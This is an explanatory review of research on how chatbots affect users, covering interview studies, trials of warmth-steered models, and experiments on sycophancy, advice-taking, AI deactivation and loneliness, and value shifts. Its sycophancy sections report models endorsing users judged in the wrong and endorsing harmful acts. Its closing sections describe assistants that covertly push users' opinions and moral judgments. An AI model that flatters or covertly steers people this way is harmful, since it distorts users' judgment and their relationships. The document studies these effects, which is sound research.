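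The participants were all academics recruited through the team's personal networks, and they used the chatbot as a tool. People who treat a chatbot as a friend or partner have more reason to try to change it. In *User-Driven Value Alignment*, Fan, Pei and Xiao (2024) analysed 77 social media posts about biased or discriminatory remarks by AI companions and interviewed 20 experienced users of such companions. They identified six types of discriminatory statement and seven strategies users adopted to correct their companions, including gentle persuasion and expressing anger.

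People do these things with someone they want to keep in their lives, and few of the academics would have bothered to persuade a chatbot gently. The companion users were acting on their values, with some emotional strain. A single rating of the companion would miss this, because users who love it might rate it highly and still object strongly to what it said. Fan and colleagues chose posts about discriminatory remarks and interviewed experienced users, so we cannot tell from their numbers how common the problem is or how many people gave up on a companion early. Users may also have been wrong to believe that persuasion worked. Researchers could test this by raising the same subject with the companion a week later and comparing its answers with those of companions whose users had not objected.

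### 80,508 interviews

Studies of 12 or 20 people can show what kinds of conflict exist but not how common they are. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tried to learn both by having Claude conduct the interviews. For one week in December 2025, it invited Claude users to talk to Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude instructed to ask set questions and follow up on the answers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports on 80,508 interviews in 70 languages with people in 159 countries. Claude also sorted the answers, recording one main wish for each person and every worry they raised.

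| Main wish | Share | Most common worries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% | Unreliable answers | 26.7% |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% | Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Managing daily life | 13.5% | Human autonomy | 21.9% |
| Free time | 11.1% | Declining mental skills | 16.3% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Lack of regulation | 14.7% |
| Changing society | 9.4% | Misinformation | 13.6% |
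| Starting a business | 8.7% | Surveillance and privacy | 13.1% |
| Learning | 8.4% | Malicious use | 13.0% |
| Creative expression | 5.6% | Loss of meaning or creativity | 11.7% |

Another 11.7% worried that AI is too restricted, and 10.8% that it is too agreeable. Developers could address both worries by making an assistant more willing to tell people unwelcome truths.

The interviewer first asked what people would want AI to do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Many began with productivity. It then asked what achieving that would make possible, and other priorities came up, such as more time with family for people who had wanted AI to handle their email. One office worker in Colombia first said that AI made her more efficient, then that it had let her cook with her mother the previous Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. A survey that asked only the first question would have recorded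 these people as wanting productivity, and a developer who relied on it might have built them a tool for answering more email.

The second answer isn't necessarily closer to what people value than the first. In McKinlay and colleagues' terms, the follow-up moves from a goal towards the value behind it. But asking what productivity would make possible assumes that people want it for the sake of something else, and family is a respectable thing to name. A person who loves her work might say "family" because "more work" sounds like a strange answer. Anthropic doesn't report how many people's answers changed in this way. It could test the effect by asking only a random half of interviewees the follow-up question, and by asking some of those who began with family time what that would make possible.

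The interviews also found mixed feelings that a single satisfaction score would not show. People who valued AI for emotional support were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. One South Korean user talked to Claude while a friendship was under strain, because Claude seemed to understand, and later regretted it: "I should have talked with that friend, not you." The friendship ended. The user would probably have rated each of those conversations highly at the time. This is one person's account, and the friendship might have ended anyway, but the user did withdraw their approval on reflection and could say why.

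### What people say they do

In an earlier project, Anthropic (2025) used the same tool to interview 1,250 professionals about AI at work: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 from creative occupations and 125 scientists. Of these, 65% described AI's main role as augmentation (working on tasks together with them) and 35% as automation (doing the tasks for them). Anthropic compared these descriptions with its separate analysis of conversations with Claude, in which 47% of tasks were augmentation and 49% were automation.

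Anthropic suggests that people may like to think of themselves as more involved than they are, or more generally that self-reports may differ from behaviour. It also gives three explanations that involve no misjudgement: the professionals and the Claude users were different people, the professionals may have used other companies' products for some tasks, and a conversation can look like automation when the user goes on to rework the result elsewhere.

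There is also a simpler problem. The 65% is a share of people and the 47% is a share of tasks. Suppose that 100 people do equal numbers of tasks, that 65 of them collaborate with AI on 60% of theirs, and that the other 35 collaborate on 23%. Then 65% would be right to call their use mainly collaborative, yet

0.65 × 60% + 0.35 × 23% ≈ 47%

of all tasks would be collaborative. The two figures are therefore compatible even if everyone described their own use perfectly.

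The creative professionals are better evidence of a gap, because it appeared within single interviews. All 125 said they wanted to stay in control of their work, but many admitted that AI sometimes made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas". They knew this and were not entirely happy about it, which looks more like a gap between intention and behaviour than a lack of self-knowledge.

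Linking each person's interview to their own conversations would settle much of this, because both sources would then cover the same people. Anthropic now tells interviewees that it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude, and may compare the answers of people who take part more than once. The linked data would still miss what people do with other products or after closing the chat.

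### Claude as interviewer and coder

The 80,508 interviews were with people who already used Claude and chose to accept an invitation to talk about AI. People who had tried it and left were unlikely to be included. The finding that 81% say AI has taken a step towards what they want is therefore weak evidence about the public, or even about everyone who has tried an assistant. The large sample does not correct for this, because it reduces only random sampling error. In a random sample of this size, that error would be about 0.3 percentage points either way for the 18.8% who wanted professional excellence.

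How the interviews are coded can also change the results by much more than 0.3 points. Unreliability was a worry for 27% of people when Claude sorted the answers to the question about concerns, but 37% when it looked for the same problem anywhere in the interview. The Day study is a reason to check Claude's coding against human readers, because the models in that study overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition when they inferred values from conversations. Those models came from a different company and did a different task, but a similar bias in Claude could inflate the number of people who appear to worry about autonomy.

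Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions*, accept that AI tools can support social research but deny that an AI interviewer does what a human one does. They argue that a human interviewer responds to tone and demeanour, draws on shared experience, and reflects on how her own background affects what people tell her. A person who grew up poor, for example, may talk more freely about debt to an interviewer who did too. They argue that an AI has no such background but still isn't neutral, since it can reproduce the assumptions in its training data. They also note that Anthropic did not disclose how it had instructed the model to choose follow-up questions.

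The missing instructions are a serious problem because the shift from productivity to family depends on a follow-up. It is less clear that people hold back from an AI. Cotter and colleagues do not compare human and AI interviews of similar people, and some users evidently find a machine easier to talk to. One graduate student in the larger study had started telling Claude things she couldn't tell her partner. Yun and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting chatbots can reduce the pressure to give socially acceptable answers.

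That pressure may return when the subject is the chatbot itself. In experiments published in 1999, Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney had people work with a computer and then evaluate it. People rated the computer higher when it asked the questions itself than when they answered on another computer or on paper. In Anthropic's studies, Claude interviewed people about AI, and many of them use Claude. After the 1,250 interviews, 97.6% of the professionals rated their satisfaction with the conversation at 5 or more out of 7, and 99% said they would recommend the format. They may have enjoyed the interviews, but ratings this high make it hard to tell a good interview from a mediocre one. Anthropic lists the AI interviewer as a possible influence on people's answers.

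Anthropic could measure the effect of politeness by randomly assigning people to be interviewed by Claude, another company's model or a human, with the same opening questions for everyone. It has published the transcripts of the 1,250 interviews, so outside researchers can at least have people recode the answers and check whether they get the same percentages.

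## Randomised trials of what users like and what benefits them

In Anthropic's interviews, people who valued AI for emotional support were especially likely to fear becoming dependent on it. Talking to a chatbot may have made them dependent, or people who rely heavily on others may also rely heavily on chatbots and worry about it. Interviews cannot separate these explanations, because the interviewees had chosen how to use AI. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which assistant each person gets, or whether they get one at all.

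### What a lottery adds

Suppose a chatbot has no effect on loneliness. Of 200 people, 100 score 60 on a loneliness scale and 100 score 40. The chatbot appeals more to lonely people, so 60 of them use it, compared with 20 of the others. Users then have an average score of 55 and non-users about 47, which makes the chatbot look harmful. If a researcher instead gives it to 100 people at random, each group will contain about 50 lonely people and have an average score of about 50.

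Following the same people over time only partly solves this problem. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed 439 users of companion chatbots and found that sustained use predicted lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. But a marriage breakdown during the study might have led someone to see fewer people, feel worse and talk to the chatbot more.

People's choices can also affect how they rate an assistant. In experiments by Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, participants said whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a person or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation, regardless of their answer. Participants rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had wanted to talk to an AI. A survey of people who already use AI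 for support would therefore overestimate how highly others would rate it.

### Setting a model's warmth

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials with a total of 3,534 British adults. In the larger one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a second survey about a month later.

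Within each trial, the researchers randomly varied how relationship-seeking the model's behaviour was. A relationship-seeking model jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, talks about itself and acts invested in the user. The researchers also randomly varied whether people discussed emotional topics or British policy, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations.

To control the model's warmth they used a steering vector. As a language model processes text, it represents each piece of a word as a long list of numbers, which it changes through a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, and researchers add it to the model's own list at one layer. If the model's list is a and the steering vector is v, the next layer receives

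a + λv,

where λ sets the strength. With invented lists of three numbers, a = (0.2, 1.0, −0.5) and v = (0.4, −0.2, 0.1), a strength of 0.5 gives (0.4, 0.9, −0.45). A strength of −1 subtracts the vector and gives (−0.2, 1.2, −0.6).

The team found v by training it on nearly 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. Training adjusted v until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. The team then set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, producing five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm.

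Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can override them. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, instructed models changed their style by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models changed theirs by less than a quarter of a point. In a preliminary study with 297 people, perceived warmth rose steadily with steering strength (λ), and the replies remained coherent. However, the steering vector also increased sycophancy in automated tests, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trials used. Some of the effects that Kirk and colleagues attribute to relationship-seeking may therefore come from the model agreeing with people.

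### A month of daily conversations

The table compares people who had the two warmer versions with people who had the two colder ones. Ratings run from 0 to 100, and the health scores are in standard deviations.

| Measure | Average lead of the warmer versions | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 | Lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 | Flat |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 | Lead shrank |
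| Sadness when the week's chats ended | 6.0 | Lead grew |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | 5.8 | Measured at the end |
| Emotional health | 0.00 | Measured at the end |
| Social health | 0.04 | Measured at the end |

Engagingness ratings of the warmer versions fell by 0.17 points per session as people tired of them, while ratings of the colder versions rose by 0.19 points per session. The gap between them narrowed over the 20 sessions, and slightly more than half of that change came from the colder versions' higher ratings. A warmth strength of 0.5 produced the highest ratings and the most attachment, while a strength of 1 put people off. Among 100 commercial and open models scored on the same scale, the typical 2025 release was at about 0.28, closer to the most appealing version than to the coldest ones.

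Kirk and colleagues interpret the combination of falling enjoyment and rising sadness as a sign that people came to want the AI more while liking it less. The ratings fit that theory but test it only indirectly. Participants rated whether they felt sad that their conversations were finished for the week, and people also feel sad when a good holiday ends. Most of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose the AI for good. The study also couldn't show whether a stronger urge to use the AI led to more frequent use, because the researchers had fixed the timetable and paid people to keep to it. Participants' stated intention to seek AI companionship is better evidence. It was higher after a month with a warmer model, while a single session had no such effect a month later. Shi and colleagues found something similar in a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked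 to an AI every day. Participants' preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only if the conversations were personal.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted people into four profiles, and 23.0% showed "signals of dependency formation", wanting the AI more while liking it less. Wanting rose for 68.2% of people and liking fell for 41.1%, so 28% would show this combination by chance if the two changes were unrelated. Comparing versions of the AI is more informative, and for every 23 people who had a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more ended up with this profile. The evidence for this difference is moderate (p = 0.025 in a one-sided test for an increase).

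The finding about emotional health is firmer, because the trial could have detected even a small average benefit from warmth. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warmer model, but this advantage also shrank over the month. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy.

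But everyone in the larger trial talked to an AI, so these comparisons are only between kinds of AI. To estimate the effect of a month with any AI, the team had to compare the two trials, and it had not randomly assigned people to one trial or the other. In that comparison, people who had discussed their feelings with the AI for a month were no better or worse off than people who had used it once.

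### Training on first impressions

Developers usually collect preferences from people who are seeing an answer for the first time, which is when a warm assistant has its greatest advantage. Suppose a developer is choosing between a warm model and a cooler one whose answers are better by an amount that users would value at 6 points. Users would prefer the warm model in the first session, when its warmth gives it an 11-point advantage, but the cooler one by the twentieth, when that advantage has fallen to 4 points. A preference model trained on the first session would keep rewarding warmth, even though warmth did not raise helpfulness ratings at any point in the month.

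The trial shows that first impressions exaggerate the appeal of warmth, but people still found the warmer models more engaging after a month. Collecting the same ratings later would therefore have reduced the reward for warmth without reversing it. A developer who wanted the assistant to benefit people would have to measure something other than appeal. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, a second rating did expose the bad assistant, because buyers had by then found out what they had bought, such as a television with the wrong resolution. Users have no comparable purchase to check after a month of pleasant conversation.

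Participants in Kirk's trial also rated one model at a time, whereas people who supply training data often see two answers side by side. Comparing answers directly might make a difference in warmth more noticeable and so increase its effect, but the trial did not test this.

### How often AI takes the user's side

People also immediately like being agreed with. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, and reported that they did so "49% more often than humans".

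Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* gives that figure as "49 percent more likely", while Lee (2026), in the Korean blog post *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"), takes it to mean 49 percentage points. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed the user 39% of the time. An increase of 49% would bring that to 58%, while an increase of 49 percentage points would bring it to 88%.

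The paper's own results show that percentage points is correct. Cheng and colleagues used three sets of texts:

- On general requests for advice, the models averaged 48 above the human rate of 39%, and the paper labels this as a difference from that rate.
- On posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and where the community had judged that they did, the models endorsed the writer 51% of the time. The human rate is 0%, so a percentage increase would be impossible to calculate.
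- On statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

The 49 is probably the average of 48, 51 and 47, which is 48.7. That average would combine two comparisons with humans and one plain rate.

The human rate of 0% on Reddit comes from choosing posts with a guilty verdict, and an individual commenter might well have sided with the writer. The rates for advice and for harmful acts count only replies that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected the action. On general advice, the typical model took a clear side in 885 of 3,027 cases, so if it endorsed the user in 87% of those, it did so in about a quarter of all cases.

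### Quarrels and apologies

Cheng and colleagues then tested how this affects people. In two experiments with 1,605 participants, each participant imagined being the person in a quarrel whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Participants read an AI's reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour, and wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an endorsing or a critical chatbot for eight rounds.

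After the live conversation, people who had talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of being in the right. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Both effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. In an exploratory analysis of people's messages, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement. Yet people rated the endorsing replies as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

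Whether the reply's tone was warm or machine-like made no clear difference to these judgments. Neither did telling people that the reply came from a human or an AI, although they trusted the supposed human more. Labelling an assistant as AI is therefore unlikely to protect its users from flattery.

The experiments have no neutral condition. If one chatbot tells users they were right and the other tells them they were wrong, the gap between the two groups could come from flattery making people stubborn, criticism making them contrite, or both. Cheng and colleagues explain that when they tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. The experiments on political opinions in PsyPost's *sycophantic chatbots inflate peoples perceptions that they are better than average*, however, also included a chatbot without special instructions and a control.

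It is also harder to say who was right in the live conversations than in the imagined quarrels, because the researchers had a crowd's verdict on the imagined quarrels but only the participant's side of the real ones. Some participants presumably owed nobody an apology, and a person who always gives in might be better served by an assistant that takes her side. The researchers also did not check whether anyone apologised afterwards, and intentions often change more than behaviour does.

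Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), describes an experiment that Braden Hall and William Hart published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. Each of 438 participants picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots: one that affirmed their view, one that challenged it, or a popular model with no special instructions. People enjoyed the affirming chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one wrote longer replies, explained their thinking in more depth and felt that they had learned more.

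The ordinary model had much the same effects as the affirming one. This suggests that a product can encourage the habits that Cheng and colleagues describe even if nobody instructs it to flatter. The result is weaker evidence that the two models' effects are identical, because with about 146 people in each group, a real difference of a fifth of a standard deviation could easily go undetected. Lee's account also gives no effect sizes.

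Longer replies do not prove that people thought better, because someone who is contradicted has more to answer. Participants also reported how much they had learned but were not tested on it. Still, the experiment shows that people's judgments of a conversation can conflict, since participants preferred one chatbot but felt they had learned more from another.

Developers can reduce this kind of agreement. Stanford (2026) reports that Cheng's team has made models less sycophantic, and that having a model begin its reply with "wait a minute" makes it more critical. But users like the less sycophantic models less, and rewarding thumbs-up ratings pushes developers towards more sycophantic ones, as OpenAI found with a GPT-4o update in 2025.

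### Following an assistant's advice

A chatbot's agreement with its users could matter more if they follow its advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested whether people do this with 2,302 British adults. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the first group said they had followed the AI's advice.

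That figure is less striking next to the control group, where 59.5% said the same about advice on their hobbies. People followed advice about serious matters more than 60% of the time. They were a little more likely to follow it if the model had received personal information about them (77.7% against 73.6%).

But the trial had no group that got no advice. If an AI tells someone to walk more or talk to her manager, she may have been about to do so anyway. The trial also relied on people's own reports of what they did. And people do not accept all advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI gave bad reasons for it.

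Following the advice brought no measurable benefit over talking about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, the advice group scored slightly lower on a combined measure of wellbeing, by roughly 0.09 standard deviations. At follow-up the difference was roughly 0.02, and the confidence interval included zero.

The same data show why random assignment mattered. Comparing people who followed the personal advice with those who ignored it would have been misleading. Those who followed it improved more, but people who followed advice about their hobbies improved at least as much. The researchers randomly assigned who received personal advice, but participants chose whether to act on it. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better later.

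A single conversation is also a small intervention. Someone who starts looking for a better job because of an AI's advice might be less happy three weeks later and much happier after a year. The finding is evidence against quick improvements in wellbeing, but it leaves open whether good advice helps later.

### Two weeks without AI

These trials all gave people an assistant, but *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that took assistants away. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and randomly assigned them to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked whether people had sent messages to ChatGPT from another device.

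Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, about 54% of the two-week group would be less lonely than the average person in the one-day group. The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt more supported. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect on emotional state or broader wellbeing, and no change in how long people worked.

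A plausible explanation is that people ask an AI for help they would otherwise seek from someone they know, such as asking their mother for a recipe. In 7.7% of the written answers, participants did describe turning to others for help they would have sought from AI, but 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives.

The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The p-value for loneliness was 0.028, but the team had two main predictions, one about loneliness and one about emotional state. A simple correction for testing both would raise the p-value to 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The later survey and the reports of more social contact point in the same direction, which makes a chance result less likely, but all of these answers came from people who knew they had given up AI and may have expected to benefit.

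Many people also left the study. In the two-week group 85.9% completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. We can estimate how much this could matter. If the people who left would have become less lonely than those who stayed, and by the same amount in both groups, that amount would have to be nearly 0.9 standard deviations to create a false effect of 0.10. That seems unlikely. But suppose that people left the two-week group because they felt lonely without AI, while people left the one-day group because they were busy with friends. A difference of 0.25 standard deviations from those who stayed, in opposite directions, would then be enough. (The main analysis also used answers that people had given before leaving, which should reduce the problem.)

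The groups were also paid differently. People who kept to the two weeks received an $80 bonus, and those who kept to the single day received $5.71, which probably explains why fewer people left the two-week group. The money might also have slightly affected how participants felt or what they could afford to do with friends. A future trial could avoid this by paying both groups the same.

This result comes from taking away AI as people now use it, and a product with other aims may have the opposite effect. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a multi-institution trial of Flourish, an app designed to improve wellbeing. Loneliness fell over the semester among participants with and without the app, but faster among those who had it.

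### How the trials compare

The table summarises four of these trials. Effects are in standard deviations unless otherwise noted. The effects for Cheng and colleagues' live conversations are estimates based on the published confidence intervals.

| Trial | What it compared | During or soon after use | Weeks later | Dropout | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmer and colder models | 11 points out of 100 for engagingness | 0.00 for emotional health | 9% | Llama 3.1, from 2024 |
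| Cheng and colleagues | Endorsing and critical chatbots | 0.6 for feeling in the right, −0.25 for willingness to make amends | Not measured | Single sitting | Not a current model |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Personal advice and hobby chat | −0.09 for wellbeing | −0.02 for wellbeing | 5% | GPT-4o, from May 2024 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days and one day without AI | −0.10 for loneliness | −0.16 for loneliness | 14% and 26% | What people used in mid-2026 |

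The large effects are on what people think of a conversation, or of its subject, just after it ends, while effects on their lives weeks later are small or absent. This is partly expected, because a chatbot's opinion of a quarrel can directly influence how a user sees it, whereas the user's general wellbeing also depends on health, work and relationships. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would be hard for one person to notice, but it could still matter across hundreds of millions of users.

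Participants knew different amounts about what the researchers were testing. In Kirk's trial, they did not know that there were five versions of the model, so they could not easily guess which answers the researchers expected. Cheng's participants could tell whether their chatbot agreed with them, but not that others were using a different one. In the advice trial, people knew whether they were discussing a problem or a hobby, and the researchers had told them to treat the AI's advice with caution. In the deactivation trial, people knew whether they were giving up AI for two weeks, so their expectations are most likely to have affected the results there, although that trial is also the closest to ordinary life.

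It is also the only one of the four that tested roughly the assistants people use now. Cheng and colleagues submitted their paper in October 2025 and tested models including GPT-4o. Newer models may flatter less, or do it more skilfully. The experiments on people should stay relevant longer than the figures for particular models, because people's fondness for agreement is unlikely to change with each release. Researchers have to keep measuring how often current assistants appeal to that fondness.

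### From wellbeing to values

An assistant can serve a user's values without improving her wellbeing, and vice versa. The woman who quarrelled with her friend might have felt worse for weeks after sending the frank message and still been glad she sent it. People look after ill parents, train for difficult professions and tell unwelcome truths, often knowing it will not make them happier. Conversely, an assistant that persuaded the woman she had done nothing wrong might have spared her a bad week without serving her values.

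The trials measured wellbeing partly because it is easier to measure than whether an assistant serves its users' values. Researchers can give everyone the same loneliness questionnaire, but people's values differ. Almost everyone also considers loneliness bad, so users would need a good reason to accept a product that increases it. Some might have one, such as a single parent who uses AI to finish work before the children come home and may think the time with them is worth seeing fewer colleagues.

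Few of these trials asked participants what they valued. Shi and colleagues came closest, by asking people how much qualities such as confidentiality and good advice mattered to them when choosing someone to confide in. Zhao and colleagues measured autonomy and competence, two of the needs in Deci and Ryan's theory. People who went without AI for 14 days showed no clear difference on either measure during that time, but two weeks after the experiment they scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on both. The later increase might reflect a lasting change in how they used AI, or satisfaction at having completed a difficult task.

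How much participants used AI afterwards could show whether they approved of going without it. The two-week group reported using AI less than the one-day group did, by 0.43 standard deviations, but the usage records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups. The records cover fewer people and only ChatGPT, so they can't rule out a real reduction. If most of the reported reduction didn't happen, participants may have concluded that they ought to use AI less but failed to do so, which would be another example of the gap between intention and behaviour.

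The trial also recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Anyone who needed it for a job, a disability or a cherished project would probably have asked for more, and might have lost something important during the two weeks without it. The average effect on all ChatGPT users could therefore differ from the average in the trial.

Researchers could account for values in a trial without a new theory of what values are. Before randomly assigning participants, they could ask each person what she most wants help with and what she does not want to give up for it, such as time with friends or writing in her own words. Afterwards, they could ask whether she got that help without giving those things up. The trial could then count an assistant as a success for one person and a failure for another, even if both were equally happy.

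Researchers could also let participants compare versions of the model. Each participant in Kirk's trial used only one version, so none could say which they would rather keep using. In a new trial, everyone could use a warmer version for two weeks and a colder one for two weeks, in random order, and then choose which to keep for the next month. Their choice would rest on more than a first impression. Some participants might enjoy the warmer version more but still choose the colder one, and the researchers could ask them why.

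## Experiments on whether conversation changes users' values

A trial can record people's values and later check whether an assistant served those values, but this works only if the values stay the same in between. Suppose a man is offered a better job in another city, but his partner wants to stay where they are. He tells a researcher that the relationship matters more to him than his career. Then he talks the offer over with an assistant, comes away caring more about his career, and takes the job. The assistant served him badly by the values he stated beforehand but well by the values he holds now. It also helped to produce the later values, which makes them a questionable standard even though he has thought more about them.

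Psychologists generally find that a person's values change slowly, over years. However, *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed experiments that tried to change them. According to Rahman and colleagues, the review covered 25 experiments and found small to medium effects. Those experiments targeted particular values, for example by asking people to analyse their reasons for holding them, whereas an assistant that helps someone think through a decision usually isn't trying to change a particular value.

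### A thinking partner that recommends nothing

In September 2026 Rahman and colleagues reported a preregistered study of this ordinary kind of help. Each of 200 American adults read three real dilemmas from Reddit in turn and wrote advice to each poster. All three dilemmas set the poster's interests against other people's. In one, the poster must choose between a better-paid job elsewhere and a city that suits both them and their partner. In another, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the family's reputation. In the third, a 23-year-old who provides most of the care for a disabled sibling has signed a lease two hours away.

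After each piece of advice, participants answered 19 of the 57 items in the PVQ-RR, a questionnaire on Schwartz's values. They answered about themselves, not the poster, and saw no item twice.

Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an action or argue for any value. The other 50, the control group, read a fixed AI-written text about the same dilemma. Nobody had help from AI with the first or third dilemma.

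### Scoring a change in priorities

Schwartz's theory concerns how important a person's values are relative to each other, but some people give everything a high rating. Researchers therefore centre the scores by subtracting a person's average rating across all the items from each of her scores. Someone who answers 5 to every item and someone who answers 3 to every item then both have centred scores of zero.

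Rahman and colleagues combined Schwartz's four broad groups of values into one score:

personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10.

Each group's weight is the number of items in it. A positive score means a person gives more importance to values concerning her own interests than to values concerning her relations with others, and a negative score means the reverse. For example, a woman who averages 4.5 for openness, 3.5 for self-enhancement, 4 for conservation and 5 for self-transcendence scores 4.07 − 4.5 = −0.43. If she later raises each of her three self-enhancement answers by one point, her score rises to 0.

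Centring does not change this score, because it subtracts the same amount from both halves. It does change the scores for the four groups when researchers look at them separately, and this can mislead. When the woman raised three of her 19 answers by one point each, her average rose by 3/19, or 0.16. Her centred score for self-transcendence therefore fell by 0.16, although her answers about caring for others had not changed.

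For each model, the researchers then took the change in personal focus from the first dilemma to the second and subtracted the control group's change over the same period. This removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as practice with the questionnaire.

### A shift that faded within one task

Compared with the control group, personal focus rose by 0.43 points (0.51 standard deviations) among people who talked to ChatGPT, 0.38 points (0.46) with Claude and 0.31 points (0.37) with Gemini. If scores follow a bell curve, these shifts would move someone from the middle of the group to between the 64th and 70th percentiles.

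All four groups started slightly on the social side. After one short conversation, the average in all three chat groups was on the personal side. A researcher who judged an assistant by which side its users leaned towards on average would have reached opposite verdicts before and after that conversation.

More than half of the shift came from self-enhancement, the group of values that includes achievement and power. Centred scores for self-transcendence fell, but the uncentred scores hardly changed. Participants rated ambition as more like them but did not report caring much less about other people.

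By the third dilemma, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant. The chat groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27, while the control group's rose by a further 0.11. Roughly a third of the gap therefore closed because the control group's scores changed, so the smaller differences don't show that participants had returned exactly to where they started.

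The three models had similar effects, but the study was too small to show that the effects were the same. The largest gap between models was 0.15 points, and the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.37 points or more, nearly as large as the shift itself.

Participants' ratings of the assistant poorly predicted how much their priorities shifted. Seven ratings, of qualities such as likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness, together explained 7.5% of the variation in the shift. In a group of 150, seven sets of random numbers would explain nearly 5%. The ratings may still be modestly related to the shift, but a developer could not use satisfaction scores to identify the users whose priorities had changed.

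The conversations affected the advice participants wrote, which resembled their own assistant's messages more than the same model's messages to someone else about the same dilemma. But the researchers did not score which side the advice took. A participant might have rated achievement more highly and still told the poster to stay with their partner, so the study does not show that the shift affected anyone's decision.

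### Assistants with a side to argue

Earlier experiments used AI that favoured one side of an issue. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, and others had a writing assistant, built on the older model GPT-3, that suggested sentences for one side only. Afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The effects were 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Only 30% of participants noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced when the assistant contradicted their own view, and only 10% noticed when it agreed with them.

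Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask participants what they had believed before taking part, because people who have just stated a view may feel bound to keep to it. The assistants shifted these recollections too, by 14% of a standard deviation. Researchers therefore cannot reliably find out a user's earlier values by asking her to remember them.

These were opinions about one subject, social media, and people can change them without changing their values. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to values by studying moral judgments. In Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. Participants discussed four of the acts with a chatbot for five minutes each, and the chatbot secretly tried to lower ratings above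 5 and raise ratings below 5. After rating the other four acts, participants instead chatted about a neutral subject, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

| Average rating of immorality | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

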